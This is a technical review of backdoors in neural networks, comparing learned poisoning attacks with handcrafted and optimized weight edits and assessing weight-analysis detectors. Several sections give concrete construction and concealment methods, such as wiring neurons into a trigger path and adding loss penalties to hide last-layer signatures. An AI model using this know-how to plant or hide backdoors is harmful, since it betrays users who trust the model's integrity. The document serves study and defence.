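# Detectability of handcrafted and learned backdoors in neural networks

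## What a backdoor is and what a defender can examine

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier is about as accurate on ordinary images as one without a backdoor, but when the trigger is present, it outputs a label the attacker chose. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a sticker on a road sign or, in a language model, a phrase.

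An attacker can create a learned backdoor by training a model on poisoned examples, a handcrafted backdoor by setting the parameters directly, or an architectural backdoor by adding operations to the model's structure. An optimized weight edit falls between learned and handcrafted backdoors because it changes selected weights directly but uses an optimization procedure to choose their new values. Any of these methods may leave traces, meaning measurable differences from a clean model. A defender needs to know whether the method of insertion affects how easy those traces are to find.

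*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, dates the first attacks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018. The problem arose because deep networks were expensive to train, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a model somebody else had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In their scenario, the user sends the supplier a training set and a description of the network, gets the trained parameters back, and accepts the model if it reaches a certain accuracy on held-out images.

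Gu and his co-authors trained a detector for US traffic signs on data that included pictures of signs with stickers on them, which they had deliberately mislabeled. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector's average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector trained without these pictures. It misclassified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. They then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. A user who checked only the accuracy on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject this model.

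### A trigger of sixteen pixels

Most of the attacks on image classifiers discussed here overwrite part of the picture. If x is the original image and x' is the image with the trigger, then

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here Δ is the pattern and m is the mask, a grid of 1s and 0s with the same height and width as the image. The formula applies to each pixel separately, so a pixel takes its value from Δ where m is 1 and keeps its original value where m is 0. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use this formula to state the attacker's goal. For every test image x, the backdoored classifier f should give f(x') = y_t, where y_t is the target class, and should still label x itself correctly.

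In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger for MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. The mask therefore has 16 ones and 768 zeros, and Δ is white at the 16 positions where the mask is one. Suppose the target class is 4. The backdoored model classifies a clean 7 correctly but classifies the same image as a 4 when the white square is added.

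Two numbers describe how well this attack works. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, which was 99.90 percent in this example. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger. It was 98.54 percent, compared with 98.88 percent for a model that Wang and his co-authors trained the same way on clean data, a difference of 34 mistakes in 10,000 test images. The direction of such a difference doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a trigger of one bright pixel, the error on clean images was up to 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor in some cases and 0.05 points lower in others.

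A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, though both involve altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker makes an adversarial example by fitting the alteration to one image, without changing the model. A single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, but only after someone has put the backdoor into the model.

### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, then sums the results and a constant, the bias. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. The neuron then applies a simple function to the sum, very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Because of the ReLU, a neuron can stay at exactly zero on nearly all clean images and become active only when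 the trigger appears.

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers. These layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds wherever a certain pattern occurs. The map of a filter's responses is called a channel. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and the model outputs the class with the highest logit. So however an attacker builds a backdoor, the trigger must make the target class's logit the highest.

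Ordinary training sets a network's parameters by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and the training program repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If some of the training images contain a white square and are labeled 4, the loss falls when the network associates the square with that label. Gradient descent then builds the association without anyone choosing which neurons will hold it. Someone who writes a backdoor by hand picks the neurons and sets their weights.

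Gu and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoors in their own models. In the digit classifiers, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign detectors had no such filters, but their last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that activated only when the sticker was in the picture. A defender could not have found these neurons in the same way, because the researchers located them by comparing activations on images with and without the sticker, and a defender does not know what the sticker looks like.

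### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls only the training examples can make learned backdoors but not handcrafted ones. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the usual case: the attacker poisons a dataset, publishes it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and waits for a victim to train on it. The victim's code, loss function and architecture are standard. The attacker never modifies the parameters, so any traces of the backdoor in the weights come from the victim's own training run.

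An attacker who controls the training code has more options. The code can add the trigger to some of the data as it enters the model, leaving the stored dataset clean. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models for tabular data, defines code poisoning this way. The code can also contain an altered loss function that rewards the backdoor. In both cases the model learns the backdoor through gradient descent. But training code normally also defines the model's structure and saves its parameters, so in principle an attacker with full control over it could add an operation to the structure or edit some weights just before saving. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, lists tainted architecture code and malicious compilers among the routes by which architectural backdoors get into models.

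The supplier of a finished model can insert any kind of backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues listed setting the parameters by hand among the things a dishonest trainer may do, although they inserted the backdoors in their own experiments by poisoning the training data. Hong and colleagues did set parameters by hand, and they described three situations in which this is practical. A training service can edit a model after training it. An insider can edit a model that belongs to their company. An attacker can also download a published model, insert the backdoor and upload the result, without needing the original training data.

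A user who prescribes the architecture and checks it can still limit the supplier. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest design for a backdoor would be a second network that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. The user in their scenario would notice the extra parts, so the backdoor has to fit into the weights of the network that the user ordered. A user who takes both the architecture and the parameters from a repository sets no such limit.

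Government guidance makes a similar division. In slides on a taxonomy of attacks, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code and query access as separate capabilities. The institute published such a taxonomy as *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Query access means that the attacker can only send inputs to the model, which is normally too little for a backdoor. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) does use the term "backdoor" for an attack that alters neither data nor weights and needs no trigger, but such an attack inserts nothing that an inspection of the model could find.

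### What the receiver of a model can do

Wang and colleagues assume that a defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labeled clean samples and enough computing power to test and modify the model, but does not know the trigger or whether one exists. Such a defender can look for a backdoor in two ways. Weight analysis examines the parameters using statistics, a trained detector or comparison with another model. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that makes the model assign many different images to one class. Two common methods for removing a backdoor are pruning, which removes neurons or channels suspected of carrying it, and fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data in the hope that the backdoor fades. Someone who can only query the model cannot read its weights, prune it or fine-tune it.

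Detecting a backdoor does not remove it. The user could throw the model away, but Wang and his co-authors note that this may be hard if the task is unusual or the original training data is out of reach. A cautious user can also fine-tune every incoming model to try to remove any backdoor, without ever learning which models had one. For certain weight edits, there are proofs of limits on what inspection can reveal, but removal might still work.

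Removing a backdoor can also reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs, so a defense should be judged on both attack success rate and clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that roughly 65 percent of defense papers at AI conferences and 80 percent at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48 and 39 percent, respectively, report clean accuracy. In their own experiments on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, nearly every defense either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. The exception was Metasift, which cut the attack success rate to 1 percent or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66 and 80 percent.

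Metasift belongs to a group of methods that inspect or clean the training data before training starts. This is neither detection nor removal in the sense above, since there is no model yet. Such methods are a sensible precaution for users who train on data from strangers, but they are useless against an edit made after training, because nothing in the data corresponds to the edit. Hong and colleagues make this point about handcrafted backdoors, and add that defenses which act during training miss them for the same reason. A filter that checks only the stored dataset would also miss code that adds the trigger later, and someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data to filter. Metasift's success is therefore not evidence about handcrafted backdoors, and all five attacks in the experiments by Abad and his co-authors work through poisoned training examples.

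### The matched comparison

To show that handcrafted backdoors are harder to detect than learned ones, a researcher needs to compare two backdoors that differ only in how they were inserted. They must have the same trigger, architecture and attack success rate, and the same effort must have gone into concealing them, because a difference in any one of these alone can change the result.

Trigger size is the clearest example of a property that affects detection regardless of how the backdoor got into the weights. Neural Cleanse, the detection method of Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all images to each class, and flags the network if the pattern for one class is unusually small. When the attacker's trigger covers 16 pixels, a pattern of about 16 pixels is enough for the target class, so that class stands out. When the trigger covers a fifth of the image,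 the pattern for the target class may be about as large as the patterns for other classes, so Neural Cleanse can miss the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse caught at most 10 percent of their handcrafted digit classifiers once the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, with an attack success rate still above 98 percent. This is a weakness in Neural Cleanse, but it is poor evidence that handcrafting hides a backdoor, because a learned backdoor with an equally large trigger might escape as well. Hong and colleagues attribute the evasion to the size of the trigger. They also reached a detection rate of zero with a trigger of 8 by 8 pixels by letting the attack success rate drop to 93 percent. Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that work on at least 99 percent of images, so a less reliable trigger is harder for it to recover, whether the backdoor is handcrafted or learned.

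How well a defense works also depends on the network's architecture. Abad and colleagues tested a defense called Trap and Replace on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After the defense, attacks succeeded on average about 7 percent of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51 percent of the time on a vision transformer.

When comparing handcrafted and learned backdoors, the hardest condition to match is the attacker's effort at concealment. Hong and colleagues tested their handcrafted filters against pruning and chose different ones whenever pruning removed them, while the learned backdoors in their comparison came from ordinary data poisoning. An attacker who poisons data can also try to conceal the backdoor, for instance by adding a term to the training objective that rewards evading a defense. Researchers rarely measure how well hidden an attack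 is. Abad and his co-authors found such figures in only 9 of the 183 papers, so it is often unclear whether a low detection rate is due to the method of insertion or to the care the attacker took.

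## How backdoors are learned from poisoned data and how they are written by hand

An attacker who poisons a dataset adds the trigger to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to the target class. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset as the union of a clean set and a poisoned set. The training program minimizes the average loss over all the examples, as it would on an ordinary dataset. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so checking the labels reveals no mistakes.

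### Two tasks in one loss

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, treat poisoned training as two tasks that one network learns at the same time. If the attacker has poisoned a share p of the training examples, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) L_clean + p L_backdoor

where L_clean is the average loss on the clean examples and L_backdoor is the average loss on the poisoned ones.

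Suppose the attacker poisons 10 percent of the MNIST training images, again with a white square as the trigger and 4 as the target class. A network that responds only to the shape of the digit will classify a poisoned 7 as a 7, even though it is labeled 4. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. If the network assigns 4 a probability of 1 percent, the loss on this image is 4.6. If every poisoned image had that loss, they would add 0.46 to the average loss. Once the network assigns 4 a probability of 99 percent whenever the square is present, the loss on each poisoned image is 0.01, and they add only 0.001. Gradient descent can reduce the loss this way with almost no harm to performance on clean images, because ordinary digits don't have a white square in the corner.

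The square is also much easier to learn than a digit. People write a 7 with different slants and sometimes with a bar, so the network needs a combination of features to recognize them all. The square has the same pixels in the same place every time and always comes with the same label, so one filter that responds to it and a connection from that filter to the target logit can be enough. Every poisoned image also pushes the weights on those pixels in much the same direction, whereas the updates from differently shaped digits partly cancel out. Li and colleagues similarly explain that the attacker has added an explicit correlation between the trigger and the target class, while any normal dataset contains some hard examples that take the network a long time to learn.

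Li and colleagues measured this difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They poisoned 10 percent of the training images with each of nine attacks and trained the same type of network on each version. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the image, and two attacks called FC and LBA, which target the network's internal features and slowed the fall somewhat.

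The loss also tended to fall fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is harder to learn would work less often or require more poisoned examples. This is plausible, but the loss fell more slowly for some attacks, which suggests that attackers can partly avoid it. Poisoning 10 percent of the data is also more than many attacks need. In another test, four out of six attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time with only 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 250 images. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples falls faster at higher poisoning rates, so an attacker who poisons as few images as possible probably makes the difference harder to notice.

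Li and colleagues found that deleting the examples whose loss is low early in training does not work well as a defense. The average loss on poisoned examples is low, but some have a high loss and would remain in the dataset. Two of the attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so the few that remain may be enough to create a backdoor. Waiting longer before deleting examples doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too.

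The defense proposed by Li and colleagues first widens the gap between how quickly a network learns poisoned and clean examples, then uses that gap to remove the backdoor. During early training, it pushes the loss on an example back up whenever it falls below a threshold. This keeps the loss on clean examples near the threshold, but the network learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss falls below it anyway. The defense then sets aside the 1 percent of examples with the lowest loss and reverses gradient descent on them, raising their loss so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target class. A small sample is enough because the poisoned examples all share this link. The defense worked even when half of the training data was poisoned. Li and colleagues tested it against ten attacks and report attack success rates close to random guessing, with almost the same clean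 accuracy as training on clean data.

All of this requires control over the training run, so somebody who downloads a finished model can't see how quickly the loss fell. The speed of learning is also weak evidence about the final weights. With cross-entropy, an example has less influence on the weights as the network's prediction gets closer to the label. Once the network has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples therefore have little further effect, while training on the clean examples continues for many more epochs. Determining whether gradient descent leaves a visible trace in the weights requires separate evidence.

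### A backdoor made of two neurons

An attacker who writes a backdoor by hand first decides what the neurons should compute and then chooses weights that compute it. Hong and colleagues show that a single ReLU neuron can act as a logical NOT, AND or OR, and an attacker can combine these into more complicated conditions.

A small example needs only two pixels, x1 and x2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The trigger is a black first pixel and a white second pixel, so x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Two neurons can detect it:

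h1 = ReLU(1 − x1)

h2 = ReLU(h1 + x2 − 1.5)

The first neuron, h1, computes NOT x1, so it outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and 0 when x1 is 1. The second, h2, computes h1 AND x2. The sum h1 + x2 is 2 if both parts of the trigger are present and at most 1 otherwise, so subtracting 1.5 gives a positive number only when the full trigger is present. A weight of 10 connects h2 to the target logit.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h1 + x2 − 1.5 | h2 | Added to the target logit |
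|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The trigger adds 5 to the target logit, and the other three inputs add nothing. This puts the target class ahead if the rest of the network leaves it 3 points behind the leading class, but not if the gap is 8 points. In that case, the attacker can raise the output weight from 10 to 20, which makes the trigger add 10. The other three inputs still add nothing, because h2 is zero for them. An attacker can increase the attack success rate this way without reducing clean accuracy, as long as clean images leave h2 at zero.

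Real images make this harder because most pixels are neither black nor white. If x1 is 0.2 and x2 is 0.9, then h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0.2 and the target logit rises by 2. A clean image that resembles the trigger can therefore partially activate the backdoor. The example also assumes that the network has two spare neurons, but in a trained network every neuron has weights that may matter for the normal task.

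### Writing a backdoor into a trained network

Hong and colleagues start by looking for neurons that the task hardly needs. They set the output of one neuron at a time to zero and measure the network's accuracy on a small sample of images. If the accuracy doesn't fall, they consider the neuron safe to modify. In convolutional networks, they could alter any one of about 90 percent of the filters and lose no more than 5 percent accuracy. They couldn't necessarily alter all of these filters at once, since several may do overlapping work.

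They then check which of these neurons already respond to the trigger by running the same images through the network with and without it and recording the activations. For each neuron, they fit one bell curve to the clean activations and another to the triggered activations. The separation is 1 minus the area where the two curves overlap. It is near 0 if the trigger makes almost no difference to the neuron and near 1 if you can nearly always tell from the activation whether the trigger is present.

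In an unmodified network, the curves overlap considerably even for the neurons that respond best. If the attacker connected these neurons to the target class without changing them first, the network would also assign many clean images to that class. Hong and colleagues therefore select between 3 and 10 percent of the neurons in each layer and increase the weights leading into them until the curves barely overlap. Where a neuron is more active on clean images than on triggered ones, they flip the signs of the weights. They also adjust the biases so that the selected neurons are close to zero on clean images, which helps the backdoor resist fine-tuning. Finally, they increase the weights that connect these neurons to the target logit. These weights have the same role as the 10 in the two-pixel example, but the signal comes from many neurons.

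This procedure applies to fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. An attacker can also modify the convolutional layers. Hong and colleagues replace a few filters in the first layer with copies of the trigger, so that these filters respond strongly wherever the trigger appears. They then measure how the trigger changes that layer's output and use the change as the pattern for new filters in the next layer. By the time the signal reaches the fully connected layers, clean and triggered images already produce clearly different activations.

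For deeper networks, they leave the filters unchanged and change the trigger instead. They start with an ordinary pattern, use gradients to adjust its pixels until it has a large effect on some layer inside the network, and then edit the later layers by hand. All the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition results in their main comparison come from this version, so those models combine handcrafted weights with optimized triggers.

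Across four datasets and four types of network, the handcrafted backdoors had attack success rates of at least 96 percent and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Poisoning performed better in some cases and worse in others. With a checkerboard trigger on MNIST, both methods had a success rate of 100 percent, but handcrafting reduced accuracy from 97 to 94 percent, while the poisoned model stayed at 97. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed street numbers, a fully connected network with a handcrafted backdoor and a square trigger kept its original accuracy of 81 percent and had a success rate of 96 percent, compared with 74 percent accuracy and a 93 percent success rate for the poisoned version.

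Handcrafting also needed less data. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 images for each handcrafted backdoor but poisoned 5 to 20 percent of the training set for the learned ones. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, handcrafting succeeded every time with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do comparably well.

However, an attacker who handcrafts a backdoor starts from a network that someone else has trained and uses images only to measure accuracy and activations, whereas poisoned images have to change what a network learns while it also learns from thousands of clean ones. Poisoning can also take fewer images than this comparison suggests, since Li and colleagues report that some attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned examples. What an attacker can access probably matters more than the number of images.

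### One neuron per layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to write a backdoor without using any images. Their attack, DFBA, takes over one neuron (or one filter, in a convolutional layer) in every layer except the last, forming a path from the trigger to the target logit.

The neuron in the first layer works as a switch. Cao and his co-authors set its weights to zero for all pixels outside the trigger, so the rest of the image has no effect on it. The attacker chooses the size and position of the trigger, but the neuron's remaining weights determine what the trigger looks like. Each trigger pixel takes its highest possible value if its weight is positive and its lowest if its weight is negative, which maximizes the neuron's output. The attacker can compute this pattern directly from the weights, without gradient descent.

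The attacker then sets the bias so that the exact trigger produces a small positive output, λ. Any deviation from the trigger makes the output smaller. For an image x, the output is

s(x) = ReLU(λ − Σ |w_n| · |x_n − δ_n|)

where the sum covers the pixels in the trigger area, w_n is the weight on pixel n, x_n is the value of that pixel in the image and δ_n is its value in the trigger. A clean image can activate the switch only if its weighted distance from the trigger is less than λ.

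The two-neuron example has the same form. For pixel values between 0 and 1, h2 equals ReLU(0.5 − x1 − (1 − x2)), which is a switch with weights of −1 and 1, the trigger (0, 1) and λ = 0.5. The gray pixels 0.2 and 0.9 are 0.3 away from the trigger, so the output is 0.2. If λ were 0.25, the output would be zero. A smaller λ therefore lets fewer clean images activate the backdoor, but it also weakens the trigger's signal.

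The rest of the path makes up for this by amplifying the switch's output. Each later neuron receives input only from the previous neuron on the path and multiplies it by a constant. An output of 0.5 becomes 121.5 after five layers that each multiply it by 3, while an output of zero stays zero. The last set of weights adds the signal to the target logit and subtracts it from all the others.

Cao and colleagues estimate how often a clean image would activate the path by accident. If pixel values are independent and uniformly random, the trigger covers 4 by 4 pixels, λ is 1 and every weight in the trigger area has an absolute value of at least 1, the probability is at most 2^16 / 16!, or about 3 in a billion. Their experiments are better evidence than this calculation because real pixels are not independent. The corner of a photograph, for example, may be all sky. They tested ten combinations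 of network and dataset, with at least 10,000 clean test images each. One clean image activated the path, as did every image with the trigger.

If an image doesn't activate the path, the network gives the same output as it would with the path's neurons deleted. Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from losing one neuron per layer. For a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, trained on traffic signs, accuracy fell from 96.74 to 96.70 percent. The largest loss was on ImageNet, where the accuracy of the deeper ResNet-101 fell from 77.38 to 74.70 percent. Hong and colleagues test which neurons the network can best do without, but a DFBA attacker can't, because DFBA uses no images. The attack success rate was 100 percent in all ten cases. But some pruning methods remove neurons that stay at zero on clean images, so they may remove the path.

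Cao and colleagues also repeated the attack by Hong and colleagues on MNIST, using 10,000 training images. The attack succeeded 94.59 percent of the time, slightly below the 96 percent minimum Hong's team reported, and reduced the network's accuracy from 96.49 to 95.29 percent. DFBA succeeded 100 percent of the time on the same network and left its accuracy at 95.51 percent. These small gaps are weak evidence that DFBA is the better attack, because researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors did.

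### Between learning and handcrafting

Xu and colleagues group handcrafted backdoors and DFBA with several attacks that use optimization to find new weights. This grouping makes sense for classifying attacks by the access they require, since all of them modify the parameters directly. Detection may also depend on where the new values come from. Optimized weight edits get some of their values from gradient descent, which also produces learned backdoors.

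Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, train the backdoor separately from the victim's model, which never trains on an image with the trigger. They create a very narrow network, usually one channel wide, and train it to output a large number when the trigger is present and about zero otherwise. They then write this subnet over an equally narrow part of the victim's model, set the weights between the subnet and the rest of the model to zero, and connect the subnet's output to the target logit. Gradient descent sets the weights inside the subnet, and the attacker chooses where to put it and how to connect it.

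Training the subnet makes the backdoor more flexible. Qi et al. varied the trigger's brightness, size, position and angle during training, and the subnet then recognized the trigger in photographs of a T-shirt and a notebook, and through a beer glass. The DFBA switch compares fixed pixels with fixed values, so a printed trigger photographed from an angle would probably not activate it.

To insert the subnet, the attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights. But the subnet may overwrite useful weights. In VGG-16, a wide convolutional network, it took up less than 0.05 percent of the model. When Qi and colleagues attacked ten VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10, the median loss of accuracy was 0.24 percentage points. For MobileNet-V2, which is much smaller, the median loss was 9.37 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.56 on ImageNet. A user who measured the smaller model's accuracy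 would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong, even without knowing about backdoors.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) inserts a backdoor into a model in a computer's memory by flipping bits of its weights, which are stored as eight-bit numbers. To choose the bits, the attacker first uses gradients to find the neurons that most influence the target logit. The attacker then optimizes a trigger to activate these neurons and runs gradient descent on a few weights in the last layer. The loss is the error on clean images plus the error on triggered images, as in poisoned training, but the attack changes only the selected weights, whereas poisoned training can change every parameter. On a ResNet-18 with 88 million bits, 84 flips were enough to send 92 percent of triggered test images to the target class.

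Later attacks need even fewer bit flips. One of them, ProFlip, can choose bits from any layer, according to *Aegis* (2023). In a comparison in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022), ProFlip had a success rate of 97.9 percent with 12 flips on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The paper's new attack had a success rate of 98.7 percent with 10 flips and no measured loss of accuracy. Even a few flips can change individual weights a lot. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and flipping its most significant bit moves it by 128 steps, so a dozen flips can produce a dozen very unusual weights. *Aegis* also covers TA-LBF, which flips bits to make the model misclassify one particular image. TA-LBF needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

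Some methods are hard to classify as learned or handcrafted. In one construction from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and manipulates only the random numbers that training starts from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an edit that combines an optimized trigger with carefully directed noise in the weights of the fully connected layers. The edit leaves the encoder before those layers, convolutional or otherwise, unchanged.

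The table lists results on CIFAR-10 for five of these attacks. They differ in how much of the backdoor gradient descent determines.

| Attack | What gradient descent determines | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, as tested by Hong and colleagues | All the parameters | 98% | 1 |
| Bit flips by Rakin and colleagues | The trigger and a few weights in the last layer | 92% | At least 0.2 |
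| Subnet replacement by Qi and colleagues | The weights inside the subnet | 100% | 0.24 |
| Handcrafting by Hong and colleagues | The trigger | 97% | 1 |
| DFBA by Cao and colleagues | Nothing | 100% | 0.55 |

The networks and triggers differed across these experiments, so these figures don't show which attack is best. All five attacks work most of the time and reduce accuracy only slightly, so a user can't tell from a model's performance how someone inserted a backdoor.

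Differences in triggers complicate a matched comparison of these attacks. An attacker who poisons data can use almost any pattern as a trigger, whereas the bit-flip attack, DFBA and the handcrafted CIFAR-10 models all use triggers computed for a particular network. To match the triggers, a researcher would have to use one of these computed triggers to poison the training data of a second model with the same architecture.

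## Finding backdoors by analyzing the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require the trigger, and most methods don't require images. A defender computes a score from the parameters and compares it with scores typical of clean models. Whether the score accounts for each weight's position in the network matters a great deal, because a backdoor can considerably alter one class or one neuron while leaving the overall distribution of weights almost unchanged.

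### Weight histograms

The simplest test is to examine the distribution of weights in each layer. In a trained network they roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero, so a defender can look for weights far out in the tails. Hong and colleagues expected this test and kept every edited weight below the largest weight already in its layer. To see whether the test would still work, they plotted weight histograms for clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions of their fully connected SVHN network. They chose this network because handcrafting had changed a larger share of its weights than in any of their other models. The histograms looked alike, and they conclude that a defender would struggle to identify the handcrafted model this way, even with a clean model for comparison.

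This is weak evidence that handcrafting leaves no trace. The poisoned model passed the same test, so the result doesn't favor either method of insertion. A histogram also ignores where the weights are. The last layer of this network connects 256 neurons to 10 classes, so it has 2,560 weights. If an attacker strengthens the connections from 10 percent of the neurons to the target logit, only 26 weights change, about 1 percent of the layer, and the histogram looks much the same. But those 26 weights all belong to the target class and change in the same direction.

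Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each of the 26 edited weights grows by 0.1. The target class's average weight then rises by about 0.01. By chance, the average of 256 such weights would typically vary by only about 0.003 from class to class, so the target class would be more than three standard deviations above the others. A defender who averages the weights class by class could notice an edit that doesn't show up in a histogram.

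Weight histograms are more useful against attackers who don't try to evade them, for instance when a bit flip pushes a weight far outside its layer's normal range.

### Signatures in the last layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, average the last layer's weights for each class and check whether one class has an unusually high average. They developed this score for learned backdoors, and their reasoning starts from the way gradient descent updates the weights. Let z be the activations that enter the last layer for a given image, and let w_i be the weights that connect them to class i. Training on this image changes the weights by

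change in w_i = η (y_i − p_i) z

where η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class i. The activations in z come out of a ReLU, so they can't be negative. Each image therefore raises the weights of the class on its label and lowers the weights of all other classes.

Early in training, a network with ten classes might give each class a probability of 10 percent. A picture of a ship that an attacker has labeled "cat" then raises the weights for "cat" by 0.9ηz and lowers the weights for every other class, including "ship", by 0.1ηz. A small trigger leaves most of the ship visible, so z still contains the activations typical of ships. The weights for "cat" therefore grow from pictures of ships, dogs and trucks as well as cats, instead of only from cats as they would on clean data, and their average ends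 up higher than that of the other classes.

To decide whether the highest average is an outlier, Fields and his co-authors use a standard statistic called Dixon's Q:

Q = (a_1 − a_2) / (a_1 − a_C)

Here a_1 is the highest average among the C classes, a_2 is the second highest and a_C is the lowest. If the averages for eight classes range from −0.002 to 0.030 and the second highest is 0.012, then Q is 0.018 / 0.032, or 0.56. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90 percent confidence, so the defender would suspect a backdoor that targets the class with the highest average.

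Fields and colleagues tested the score on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors. When the trigger was a small colored polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 percent of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. Triggers that applied an Instagram filter to the whole image were harder to detect. For these, the paper's text reports a 2 percent miss rate and a 9 percent false positive rate, but its table lists a 16.3 percent miss rate at the same false positive rate. The introduction's figure of 98 percent detection with under 4 percent false positives therefore seems to apply only to the polygons.

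Other results fit the explanation better. Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. On a set of German traffic signs, the score separated all 40 backdoored models from all 20 clean ones, though the backdoored models had 10 to 50 percent poisoned data, far more than many attacks need. The high average appeared both when the target class had 210 training images and when it had 2,250, so it didn't simply reflect the extra images in that class.

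The score can still miss a learned backdoor. In a model that estimates people's ages, the attack raised the target class's average weight and lowered the others, as expected, but the target class didn't become an outlier because its average had started unusually low. An attacker can also add a penalty to the training loss that keeps the average down. When Fields and colleagues tried this on the traffic signs, the signature disappeared, while clean accuracy fell from 97.6 to 95.8 percent and the attack success rate fell from 99.1 to 98.3 percent. However, the penalty left a new trace by making many of the target class's weights cluster around the same small negative value.

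The signature also seems to depend on the kind of network. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined models that predict whether a piece of code contains a defect, with renamed variables as the trigger. In four of these models, the poisoned training could change only the final layer, so the whole backdoor had to be there. The attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, yet the target class's weights showed no major shift, possibly because the argument about averages requires activations that are never negative, while language models usually pass both positive and negative values to their last layer.

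### More than the average

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why the average weight is not enough even for image classifiers. Let d be the change that the trigger causes in the activations entering the last layer, and let b_i be the bias of class i. The target class t wins against another class j if

(w_t − w_j) · z + (w_t − w_j) · d + (b_t − b_j) > 0

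where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. When j is the correct class, the first term is normally negative, because it represents the classification of the clean image. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Larger target weights can achieve this, and so can a larger target bias or a stronger signal d from the earlier layers. In one ResNet-18 whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, training had mainly raised the bias, and the target class's average weight looked normal. A backdoor that relies on a strong signal from earlier layers may need no unusual values in the last layer at all.

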